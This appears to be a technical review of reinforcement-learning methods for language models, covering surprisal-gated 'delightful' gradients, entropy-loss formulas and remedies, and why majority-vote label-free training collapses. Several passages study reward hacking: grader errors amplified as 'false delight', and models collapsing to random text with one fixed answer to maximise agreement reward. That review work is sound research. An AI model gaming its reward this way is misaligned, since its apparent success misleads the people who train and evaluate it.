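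Mei and Osband regard the counterexample as a limit of their theorem, not as a reason to avoid DG in practice. They cite their MNIST experiment, in which networks first learned to answer with one wrong digit. Unlike ordinary policy gradient, DG ended with about the same error however long that initial learning had lasted.

This shows that shared parameters alone do not make the method fail. As in the counterexample, the MNIST network shares weights across inputs, and each digit is right for some images and wrong for others. But the network can tell the images apart, while the policy in the counterexample cannot distinguish its two states. MNIST also has no equivalent of the −100, because every mistake gets a reward of 0. A harder test would include a behavior that earns a small reward in most contexts and a large penalty in a few similar ones. Language models could plausibly learn such behaviors,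 and in those cases the failures that DG suppresses might be the most important samples.

### Old data and lucky rewards

Suppressing rare failures should be especially useful with old data, which contain many actions that the current policy has learned to avoid. In *Distributed Friction*, Osband trained each MNIST network on actions chosen by a copy of itself from 1,000 updates earlier. Uncorrected REINFORCE stayed at 90% error, and exact importance weights reduced this to about 8%. DG reached 2% without using the old copy's action probabilities.

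With a zero baseline, where wrong answers cause no update, uncorrected REINFORCE did as well as DG. Much of DG's benefit on MNIST therefore seems to come from not learning from old failures. TOPR, the method of Le Roux and colleagues, also suppresses learning from such failures, but it needs the sampling probabilities.

Osband then combined four problems in the reversal task: old data, faulty programs that output only zeros, occasional random rewards and very rare correct examples. After 10,000 updates, DG could reverse sequences of about 13 tokens, compared with 8 for PMPO and 5 for PPO. Osband simulated these faults in a small model and did not test a real distributed training system.

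The gate has a corresponding weakness, because it cannot distinguish a discovery from a lucky accident. In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband gives the example of an arm that always pays $1 and a slot machine that pays $50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of $0.50. If the policy plays the slot machine 1% of the time, the baseline is about 1, so a win has an advantage of 49 and a loss has an advantage of −1. The slot machine's average advantage is 0.01 × 49 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.5, so ordinary policy gradient learns on average to avoid it. DG gives the win a gate of almost 1 and the loss a gate of about 0.01. This changes the average to 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48, so DG learns to play the worse arm more often.

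Osband reproduced this on MNIST by adding random noise to the reward whenever the network answered "0". DG did better than ordinary policy gradient when the noise had a standard deviation below 1, but near 1 its error rose sharply, while the error of ordinary policy gradient rose only gradually. Adding noise to the reward for every answer harmed both methods about equally.

Osband calls such cases "false delight" and lists grader errors and reward hacking among their causes. If a grader wrongly gives a rare response a high reward, DG amplifies that response as it would a real discovery, because its surprisal is also high. Osband suggests clipping advantages and capping surprisal, which would limit the size of each such update but not correct its direction.

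### Evidence from language models

Osband has not tested DG on a large language model and calls scale the central open question. The transformers in the later reversal experiments have about 100,000 parameters. The published results come from Osband and Mei, who both work at Google DeepMind. The code is public, but no independent group appears to have replicated the results.

The best related evidence concerns the weighting of contexts. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expansion

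$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where p is the success rate on a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and cross-entropy keeps them all. Their method, MaxRL, samples N responses per prompt and averages the updates from the correct ones, dividing by the number of correct responses instead of by N. They proved that the average update is the gradient of the first N terms. More samples therefore change what the method optimises, as well as reducing its noise.

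In terms of the vectors vₙ, MaxRL weights each prompt by the probability that at least one of its N responses is correct. The table compares this weight with those of the other methods for prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.01.

| Method | Weight of a prompt | Ratio of weights, 0.9 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | p | 90 |
| DG, zero baseline | p/(1+p) | 48 |
| GRPO | √(p/(1−p)) | 30 |
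| MaxRL, 16 responses | 1−(1−p)¹⁶ | 6.7 |
| DG, success-rate baseline, ten arms | depends on the wrong answers too | 6.0 |
| MaxRL, 128 responses | 1−(1−p)¹²⁸ | 1.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |

Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy on ImageNet when it had enough samples, while REINFORCE made little progress. They then trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, using 16 responses per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also had higher Pass@k than both the original model and the GRPO model. GRPO often lowered Pass@k when k was large.

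These results support giving hard prompts more weight in language models, as DG's second effect does. They are not evidence for the gate, because MaxRL does not use surprisal and treats all wrong responses to a prompt alike. MaxRL also requires rewards of 0 or 1. Heckel and colleagues found no notable benefit from extra weight on hard prompts in models that already reasoned well, so the gains may depend on the starting model.

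Evidence from language models gives less support to the idea that rare failures are what harm training. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) examines a method that drops tokens according to their likelihood. In training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the method dropped about a quarter of all tokens, nearly half of which carried no learning signal. Most of the rest were high-likelihood tokens with negative advantages, and keeping them led to collapse. DG would give those tokens about half weight while removing most of the weight from unlikely failures, so it might not remove this cause of collapse.

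A language-model version of DG would also have to define an action as either a whole response or a single token. If the whole response is one action, like an arm in a bandit problem, 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 give it a surprisal of 300. An advantage of +0.5 or −0.5 then makes the gate practically 1 or 0, so DG trains only on above-average responses, which lowered accuracy in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments. If each token has its own gate, as in the reversal task, most gates stay close to one half because most tokens are likely. DG then differs from ordinary policy gradient mainly at the few unlikely tokens, and the theorems about single bandits do not establish whether a reward for the whole response reliably indicates if those tokens were good choices.

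## A formula for entropy loss, tested on language models

Language models often lose most of their variety early in reinforcement learning. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. They tracked the average entropy of the models' next-token probabilities, which is low when a model is nearly certain of each token. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The paper explains the fall with a formula for a tabular softmax policy.

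### From rewards to logits to entropy

The entropy of a policy in one context is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δθ. An action's probability then changes by π(a) times the difference between its own Δθ and the policy's average Δθ. Putting this into H gives, to first order,

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)\Big(\Delta\theta_a-\sum_b\pi(b)\Delta\theta_b\Big)=-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta\theta_a\big)$$

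When the logits of likely actions rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The derivation so far uses only the softmax, so it applies to a neural network's output as well as to a table.

The next step does require a table. There, the exact policy gradient changes each logit by the learning rate η times the action's probability times its advantage A, so

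$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a policy chooses between two arms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the arms give rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. Multiplying each advantage by its arm's probability gives logit speeds of 0.16 and −0.16. The log-probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609. With two arms, the covariance between log-probability and logit speed is the product of the two probabilities, the difference in log-probability and the difference in logit speed, or 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.386 × 0.32 = 0.071. Entropy therefore starts at 0.500 and falls at about 0.071 per unit of learning rate. If the rewards are swapped, the logit speeds change sign and entropy at first rises at the same rate, because the policy has to become less certain before it can favour the other arm.

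The formula therefore links entropy loss to how good the policy already is. A pretrained model whose most likely answers tend to be right will lose entropy as soon as training starts.

### Two tests with different results

Cui and colleagues checked the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and without reusing old data. They treated each whole response as an arm, calculated the covariance across the sampled responses to each prompt, and averaged it over the batch. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest. It then settled at a lower but still positive level, and entropy kept falling. The covariance was also higher on easier problems, where the model's more probable responses are more reliably better.

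The paper's abstract says that the covariance and the entropy changes "matched exactly", but the evidence is a plot of two similarly shaped curves, without a correlation coefficient. Many quantities in a training run start high and then level off, so the similarity is weak evidence that the formula predicts individual updates.

The measurement also differs from the derivation. Cui and colleagues average the entropy over tokens but compute the covariance over whole responses, dividing each response's log-probability by its length. Some such adjustment is unavoidable because, in a table with one logit per response, any single long response is so improbable that the exact gradient would hardly change its logit.

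Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, ran a stricter test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems and recorded two covariances during training: the one in the formula above and the version for natural policy gradient, which omits the probability factor. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each covariance and the measured fall in entropy. The correlation is 1 if the covariance and the fall in entropy rank the training steps in the same order, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

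They did this in five settings: one update per batch, four updates per batch, four updates using only tokens with advantages of at least zero, four updates using only tokens with advantages of at most zero, and their own method for controlling entropy. Both the covariances and the entropy changes fluctuated noticeably, but the correlations between them were generally small. The setting with one update per batch is the most informative because it is closest to the formula's assumptions and to Cui and colleagues' own check.

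Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. They report no comparison run with plain gradient descent to test this hypothesis.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) give some support for this explanation in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, where they note that Adam can reverse the direction of an entropy change in individual contexts. But when they shifted all advantages by a constant, which changes entropy if the sampler differs from the policy, entropy moved in the same direction under Adam as under plain gradient steps. So the optimiser is probably not the whole explanation.

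Another possible cause is how the covariance has to be estimated. In the formula, it is calculated across the possible next tokens in a single context. GRPO gives advantages only to tokens that the model sampled, and after the first few words of a response, a batch usually contains just one sampled token per context. The estimate therefore has to pool tokens from different contexts, so it also depends on whether the model is more confident in good responses than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that failed responses pass through contexts where the model is less confident. This can make the pooled covariance positive even if likely and unlikely tokens have the same average advantage within every context.

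### Where the table stops matching a transformer

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) seems to report the opposite result, but its covariance uses the change in the logits, not the advantage. Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six methods and calculated this covariance over the full vocabulary. It predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding one failed run. This tests the step from logits to entropy, which follows almost directly from calculus and should hold in any softmax model if the changes are small. Jin and colleagues' test also includes the step from advantages to logits, which is probably where the prediction fails.

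Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version of the formula that does not assume a table:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big]$$

Here L(a′) is the log-probability of action a′ minus the policy's average log-probability, and u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to all the model's weights. The inner product of u(a) and u(a′) measures how much an update that makes one action likelier also affects the other. In a table it depends only on the probabilities:

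$$u(a)^{\top}u(a')=\mathbf 1[a=a']-\pi(a)-\pi(a')+\sum_b\pi(b)^2$$

With these values, the general formula reduces to the covariance. In a transformer, the inner products also depend on the network's internal features, so making "therefore" more likely might also make "thus" more likely. For this reason, Petrenko and colleagues limit the simple result to tabular policies. They can recover a similar expression by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are perpendicular and have the same length, but neither condition necessarily holds in a transformer.

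*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) assumes that every token in every context has its own logit parameter, and calls this a "weak assumption". It seems stronger than that, given how much overlap Tomihari measured between the features of different inputs.

Even the general formula covers only how an update in one context affects entropy in that same context. A training batch contains many contexts, and an update in one can change the entropy in the others. This can reverse the formula's prediction even with only two contexts. Suppose the policy picks arm 1 with probability 0.8 in context 1, and arm 2 with probability 0.6 in context 2. In each context, the likelier arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the policy is a table, with separate parameters for each context, entropy falls in both, at rates of 0.071 and 0.047.

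If both contexts instead share one pair of logits, with a fixed offset in each context that preserves the starting probabilities, the two gradients point in opposite directions. The gradient from context 2 is larger, 0.24 against 0.16, so the policy moves towards arm 2 in both contexts. Entropy rises at 0.035 in context 1 and falls at 0.016 in context 2, so total entropy rises, although the tabular formula predicts a fall in both. This happens with exact gradients and without AdamW. Repeating Jin and colleagues' runs with plain gradient descent would show how much of the mismatch comes from the optimiser, but it would not remove the effect of sharing parameters.

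Some features of real training also change entropy in ways the formula leaves out:

- **Sampling.** Many systems sample only from the likeliest tokens, while the update assumes that they sampled from the full policy. In Wang and colleagues' runs on a model with 2 billion parameters, entropy fell when they excluded overlong responses from the update and rose when they counted them as failures. With exact sampling, the runs were indistinguishable. (Jin and colleagues appear to have sampled from the full policy, so this does not explain their weak correlations.)
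- **Clipping.** If rewards are random, no action has a real advantage, and the formula predicts no average change. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless finds that the limits on changes in probability shift entropy under random rewards.
- **Rounding.** Petrenko and colleagues proved that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the ratio of new to old probability too large on average. Increases in probability then reach their limit too early, which favours entropy loss. They corrected this and switched to a more precise 16-bit format while training Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in probability. Entropy then rose, where it had previously collapsed.

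### Remedies built on the formula

Cui and colleagues used the covariance to decide which tokens to restrain. They give each sampled token in a batch a score,

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. A few tokens dominate: at the first training step, the top 0.02% had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks some of the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises changes in their probabilities.

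The score omits the probability factor, so it comes from the formula for natural policy gradient. Cui and colleagues justify this by noting that PPO and natural gradient both limit how far the policy moves. But the two gradients can change entropy in opposite directions. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, entropy falls at a rate of 0.017 under the ordinary gradient and rises at a rate of 0.024 under the natural one. The natural gradient gives far more weight to the best arm, which is rarely chosen.

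In Cui and colleagues' experiments, both remedies kept entropy well above GRPO's and improved average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. The table gives percentages.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO, higher upper clipping limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Jin and colleagues added a control that leaves out the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but picks them at random from those with positive advantages. The accuracy figures are averages over five maths benchmarks, and training used four updates per batch.

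| Method | Entropy | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |

Clip-Cov left entropy more than three times as high as random removal did. The score therefore seems to find tokens that matter for entropy, even though the covariance barely tracks the entropy change from step to step. Both results can hold because Clip-Cov only has to find some of the updates that lower entropy, not predict the total change.

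Clip-Cov probably doesn't select the tokens that Cui and colleagues emphasise. They attribute entropy loss mainly to likely tokens with high advantages. Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.37 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, which puts the average log-probability near −0.37. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so a likely token can be at most about 0.37 above that average. In a group of eight responses, the size Cui and colleagues used, GRPO's largest possible advantage is 2.65, which occurs when only one response is correct. If the average advantage is close to zero, a likely token can therefore score at most about 0.37 × 2.65 = 0.98, just below Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a response with an advantage of −0.5 scores about 2.1, which is above the limit.

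At that level of entropy, nearly all the tokens that Clip-Cov removes would thus be unlikely ones in below-average responses. Osband's gate suppresses the same kind of update. The two-armed example shows why this could preserve entropy. With the mean reward as the baseline, the rare, losing arm accounts for only a fifth of all draws, but those draws cause 80% of the expected fall in entropy.

This also weakens the random control, which differs from Clip-Cov in the sign of the advantage as well as in how it picks tokens. A fairer control would remove random unlikely tokens from below-average responses. If that control preserved as much entropy as Clip-Cov, the exact covariance score would be unnecessary.

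Preserving entropy is also not the same as improving the model. In Jin and colleagues' runs, Clip-Cov raised Pass@64 but not average accuracy. Yu and colleagues found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy across their six methods. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy but ended with one of the lowest entropies, so there it did not even do what its designers intended. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on one maths benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so this failure may be rare. (Total entropy also cannot distinguish a model that has abandoned wrong answers from one that has lost variety among correct ones.)

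Petrenko and colleagues' remedy depends less on the tabular assumption. Their method, REPO, subtracts a multiple of L(a) from each advantage, so likely actions get less credit and unlikely ones more. In their general formula, the first-order effect of this change on entropy in the same context is a squared length times a positive coefficient, so it can't be negative, whatever the architecture. The change is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which Cui and colleagues had found hard to tune. Coefficients up to 0.001 did little, and 0.01 made entropy explode. REPO instead adjusts the coefficient during training, doubling it when entropy is below its starting value and halving it when entropy is above. This adjustment can work even when the size of the effect is poorly estimated, as long as the direction is usually right.

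The version they tested, REPO-R, is an approximation, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it. It kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO on maths problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks in simulated apps. A model trained with REPO-R on one of these tasks still explored and improved when later trained on the other, while a model first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly. However, their best AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from plain RLOO with fresh data and the more precise number format, without explicit control of entropy.

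## Predicting when majority-vote training collapses

Label-free RLVR replaces the reference answer or checking program of ordinary RLVR with an answer taken from the model's own samples. *TTRL* (2025) samples 64 responses to a problem and uses the most frequent final answer as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons this label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer.

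The method often works at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of maths problems, and on two of them it did about as well as training with correct labels. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, just as the majority-vote reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. That policy earns the highest possible reward because its answers always agree. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems and then converged towards a single output after about 500 updates.

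He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that collapse depends on the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Across three random seeds for each size, no run on 32 problems collapsed and every run on 512 did.

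Majority-vote training can be safer with fewer problems, although more data usually makes training safer. He et al. suggest that with few problems the model overfits locally, becoming certain about those problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 updates, its divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This explanation does not predict how many problems it takes for training to collapse. Their theory covers one problem at a time and shows that training makes the model certain of whichever answer had the initial majority. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) adds a parameter that many problems share.

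### One problem on its own

In a problem with two possible answers, + and −, the policy answers + with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit of +. For each update, the learner samples three answers, rewards those that match the majority, and applies REINFORCE without a baseline.

If all three answers are +, which happens with probability p³, the logit moves up by 1−p. If all three are −, it moves down by p. When the answers split two to one, the upward and downward moves cancel on average. The average movement, or drift, is therefore

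$$F(z)=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The drift is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, so training on a single problem makes the more likely answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. With three samples, subtracting the group mean or using GRPO only multiplies F by a constant.

The drift on a problem grows as the policy moves away from even odds, from 0.058 at a logit of 0.5 (p = 0.62) to a peak of 0.096 at a logit of 1.32 (p = 0.79). It then falls towards zero as the policy becomes certain.

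### A push that all problems share

Now let there be N such problems. Each has a parameter uᵢ of its own, and all of them share one parameter v:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

In a language model, v could stand for anything that shifts the answers to many problems in the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. The coupling λ is how strongly v affects each problem.

The learner draws a batch of problems for each update. A problem's own parameter moves only when that problem is in the batch, but v moves every time. With learning rate η, the average change in a problem's logit is

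$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all problems. The first term makes each problem more certain of its own answer, and it gets weaker as N grows. The second moves all problems together, and its strength does not depend on N. (λ appears squared because it scales both the gradient that v receives and the effect that v has.)

Suppose half of the problems start at a logit of +0.5 and the other half at −0.5. Their drifts cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero and v doesn't change. But sampling is noisy, and a few draws might raise every logit by 0.1. The problems that favour + are then at 0.6, with a drift of 0.067, and those that favour − are at −0.4, with a drift of −0.047. The average drift is now about +0.01, which pushes all the logits further towards +.

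If the problems instead start at +2 and −2, the average push undoes the same nudge, because the side that moves away from zero now has the weaker drift. A shared bias therefore grows when the problems start undecided and shrinks when they start confident. In the two-context bandit of Schaul and colleagues, a shared parameter did harm although every reward was correct, whereas here the reward itself changes with the bias.

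### The race and the critical number

Each problem is moving towards certainty, and the danger of collapse is over once the logits pass 1.32 in size. Until then, the shared shift keeps growing. More training problems slow the move towards certainty but not the growth of the shift, so the shift has more time to grow.

To see how much it grows, let a be the size of the logits and w the shared shift. The shift grows at a relative rate of ηλ²F′(a), where F′ is the slope of the drift, while a rises at a rate of ηF(a)/N. Dividing one by the other removes time and the learning rate. Adding up the growth from the initial value of a to the edge at 1.32 gives the total increase in log w:

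$$\Lambda=\lambda^2 N\,G,\qquad G=\ln\frac{0.096}{F(a)}$$

The minority answers flip if the shift overtakes the logits before they leave the danger zone. That happens when Λ exceeds a critical value Λ_c, which depends only logarithmically on the size of the initial noise. Ding's simulations put it at about 2.6, which corresponds to a thirteenfold amplification. The critical number of problems is then

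$$N_c=\frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 G}$$

With an initial logit of 0.5, the drift starts at 0.0576 and peaks at 0.0962, so G is ln 1.67, or 0.514. If the coupling is 0.1, collapse begins at about 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514) = 506 problems. The table shows how quickly the amplification grows around that number.

| Training problems | Λ | Amplification of a small shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.66 | 1.9 times |
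| 512 | 2.6 | 14 times |
| 2,048 | 10.5 | 37,000 times |

The apparent close match with the language-model result depends on a coupling of 0.1, which was chosen for illustration and which nobody has measured in He and colleagues' language model. A coupling of 0.2 would give a critical number of about 126, and 0.05 would give about 2,000. Initial confidence matters just as much. Raising the initial logit from 0.5 to 1, which raises the probability of the favoured answer from 62% to 73%, increases the critical number from 506 to about 4,500. The bandit model does explain why there should be a threshold.

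The runs also differed in length. Ding normally trained for 300 passes through the problems, so larger sets received more updates. He et al. used 600 updates for every set size, which means 600 visits to each problem in the smallest set and only about one in the largest. With a fixed number of updates, the model still predicts a greater risk of collapse for larger sets. But because the shared shift grows at the same rate per update for every N, the model also predicts that all sets far above the threshold should collapse after a similar number of updates.

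### Four predictions in simulation

The formula ignores most of the noise, so Ding checked it against simulations that sample answers, take votes and draw batches.

The first prediction is that the probability of collapse rises sharply around a critical number of problems. At a coupling of 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, the fitted critical number was 536, close to the 506 given by the formula. The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grew three- or fourfold. In collapsed runs, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level.

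The second prediction is that the critical number of problems falls roughly as the inverse square of the coupling. It fell from 5,750 at a coupling of 0.035 to 60 at 0.28, slightly faster than the inverse square, as expected from the logarithmic effect of noise. The transition also occurred at the same critical value of Λ when the initial confidence varied, and when only some problems started out confident. A population in which 70% of the problems started out confident still collapsed, but only at about 14,700 problems.

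Batch size should matter little, and raising it from 8 to 128 increased the critical number only from 355 to 765. Problems that start beyond the 1.32 edge should never collapse. No problem changed its answer in 18 settings with 16 runs each, some of them ten times longer than usual.

GRPO gave almost the same critical number of problems as REINFORCE with three samples per problem (548 against 536). Larger groups raised the critical number, which reached 1,557 with 16 samples. With Adam, it was about nine times as high at the same coupling, but the square law still held.

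The formula approximates the model well in these simulations, but this does not show that a neural network behaves like the model, because a network has no single shared parameter of known strength.

### Measuring the coupling in a network

In a network, every weight can affect every problem. To first order, the effect of training on problem j on the logit of problem i is the inner product of two gradients:

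$$K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta z_i\cdot\nabla_\theta z_j$$

The table of all these numbers is the neural tangent kernel. For a set of N problems it replaces the single coupling λ, and Ding summarises it by three quantities. The own coupling k is the part of an update that affects only the problem it came from. The shared coupling kᵤ is how far an update on one problem moves all the others towards the same answer. The protective coupling kₛ is how far it makes the others more certain of the answers they already favour, which can happen when a skill learned on one problem helps with the rest. The critical number becomes

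$$N_c=\frac{\Lambda_c\,k}{G\,k_u-\Lambda_c\,k_s}$$

The simple model has k = 1, kᵤ = λ² and kₛ = 0. In the example above, kᵤ is 0.01, and adding a protective coupling of 0.001 doubles the critical number to about 1,020. At about 0.002, the denominator reaches zero, and no amount of data causes collapse. This is consistent with simulations, in which no run with a protective coupling of 0.0025 or more collapsed with up to 32,768 problems.

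All three quantities can be computed before reinforcement learning begins. If the kernel stayed fixed during training, they would be enough to predict whether a network will collapse.

### A small transformer with and without a shared direction

Ding tested this on two-layer transformers that read six digits and must answer + if the first three sum to more than the last three, and − otherwise. Ding first trained the networks briefly with labels, which brought them to between 82% and 92% accuracy, then switched to majority-vote training without labels.

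The plain transformer reproduced the pattern seen in language models. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the same network less certain of its answers, also led to more collapses. The plain network with 89% accuracy collapsed in 17 of 42 runs at a temperature of 1 and in 38 of 42 at a temperature of 3.

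A second version removes the shared direction by running the network twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. Any change that favours + on every input cancels out. Ding then put a shared direction back in controlled amounts, as an output bias.

| Shared coupling added, relative to a problem's total self-coupling | Runs that collapsed |
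|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. The result in the first row is partly built in, though, because a network that must give opposite answers to an input and its mirror image can hardly answer + to everything. The rows below it are better evidence for the theory, because a bias of any size makes a uniform answer possible, but weaker biases led to fewer collapses.

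### Forecasts from the initial network

For the main forecast, Ding measured the couplings and logits of each network before majority-vote training, put them into the simple model and simulated it 24 times. The forecast covered 154 combinations of network, temperature, bias and number of problems, with six real runs for each. The predicted and actual collapse rates fell on the same side of 50% in 71% of the combinations, compared with the 73% that always predicting collapse would have gotten right.

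The forecast was better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed one about 87% of the time. But much of this accuracy came from recognising the networks without a shared direction, which is easy. Among the plain transformers, the forecast was right in 67% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 81%.

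Nearly all the errors were missed collapses. In 43 combinations the forecast predicted stability but the network mostly collapsed, and the reverse happened once. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. The forecast failed most clearly for the plain network with 89% accuracy. At a temperature of 1 its G was 0.000, so the theory predicted essentially no growth of a shared shift, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

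One cause that Ding measured is that the network's features change during training, which changes the kernel. In one of the mirrored networks with an added bias, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 of the own coupling in the first pass through the data, while the shared coupling only halved. In another, the effect of an update on its own problem grew 28-fold in the first pass and about 100-fold after four. A forecast based on the initial kernel has no way to anticipate either change. (Each of these measurements comes from a single run.)

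The plain transformers need another explanation, since their kernels changed much less. With few problems, the initial answers may have been unbalanced by chance, and the network may have other ways to move many answers together. Ding did not distinguish between these possibilities.

### What the entropy bonus prevented

An obvious way to keep all problems from drifting to one answer is to reward variety across problems. Ding adds a bonus of β times the entropy of the average answer in each batch. Unlike the per-prompt entropy in the previous section, this bonus lets the model become certain on every problem, as long as the batch as a whole still contains both answers. It exerts no force when the answers are balanced and pushes back when they drift towards +. According to the theory, β = 0.5 is always enough to stop a small shift from growing.

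In the simple model, when β was at least 0.5, no run with up to 8,192 problems collapsed, and accuracy stayed near its starting level.

In the plain transformer, a large enough bonus prevented collapse to one answer. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed. With β = 0.25, 2 of 8 did, and with β of 0.5 or more, none of 24 did. But accuracy still fell to chance. The networks answered confidently and gave + and − about equally often, using a rule that was unrelated to the sums and matched no simple feature of the input more than 58% of the time.

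The kernel may explain this. The network can move many answers at once in several ways, and moving them all towards + is only the strongest. In others, some answers move towards + and the rest towards −, so the total stays balanced. The bonus does not counteract these movements, and majority voting amplifies them in the same way. Checking that the answers were still varied during such a run would not have revealed the failure.

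### How much of this applies to language models

Ding lacked the computing power to test pretrained language models, but some earlier results fit the theory. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers agreed most often, collapse came much later. The theory predicts this delay because problems on which the model is confident damp a shift shared across problems.

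When they instead took majority votes from the original model once and kept those labels fixed, training became much more stable. The simple model gives the same result, because the instability requires labels that change with the policy. With fixed labels, the drift is p(1−p) for a problem labelled + and −p(1−p) for one labelled −. After the shift of 0.1 in the earlier example, these are 0.229 and −0.240, so the average drift is negative and reverses the shift.

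Direct measurements of coupling in language models are harder to reconcile with a single shared parameter. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a small update based on one prompt changed Qwen3-1.7B-Base's output for that prompt only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an update based on a different prompt did. In batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. If all of that transfer pushed answers the same way, and an initial logit of 0.5 were typical, the formula would give a critical number of about four problems. Since 128 problems were safe in He and colleagues' experiment, most of the transfer presumably has some other effect, such as improving a way of reasoning that many problems share.

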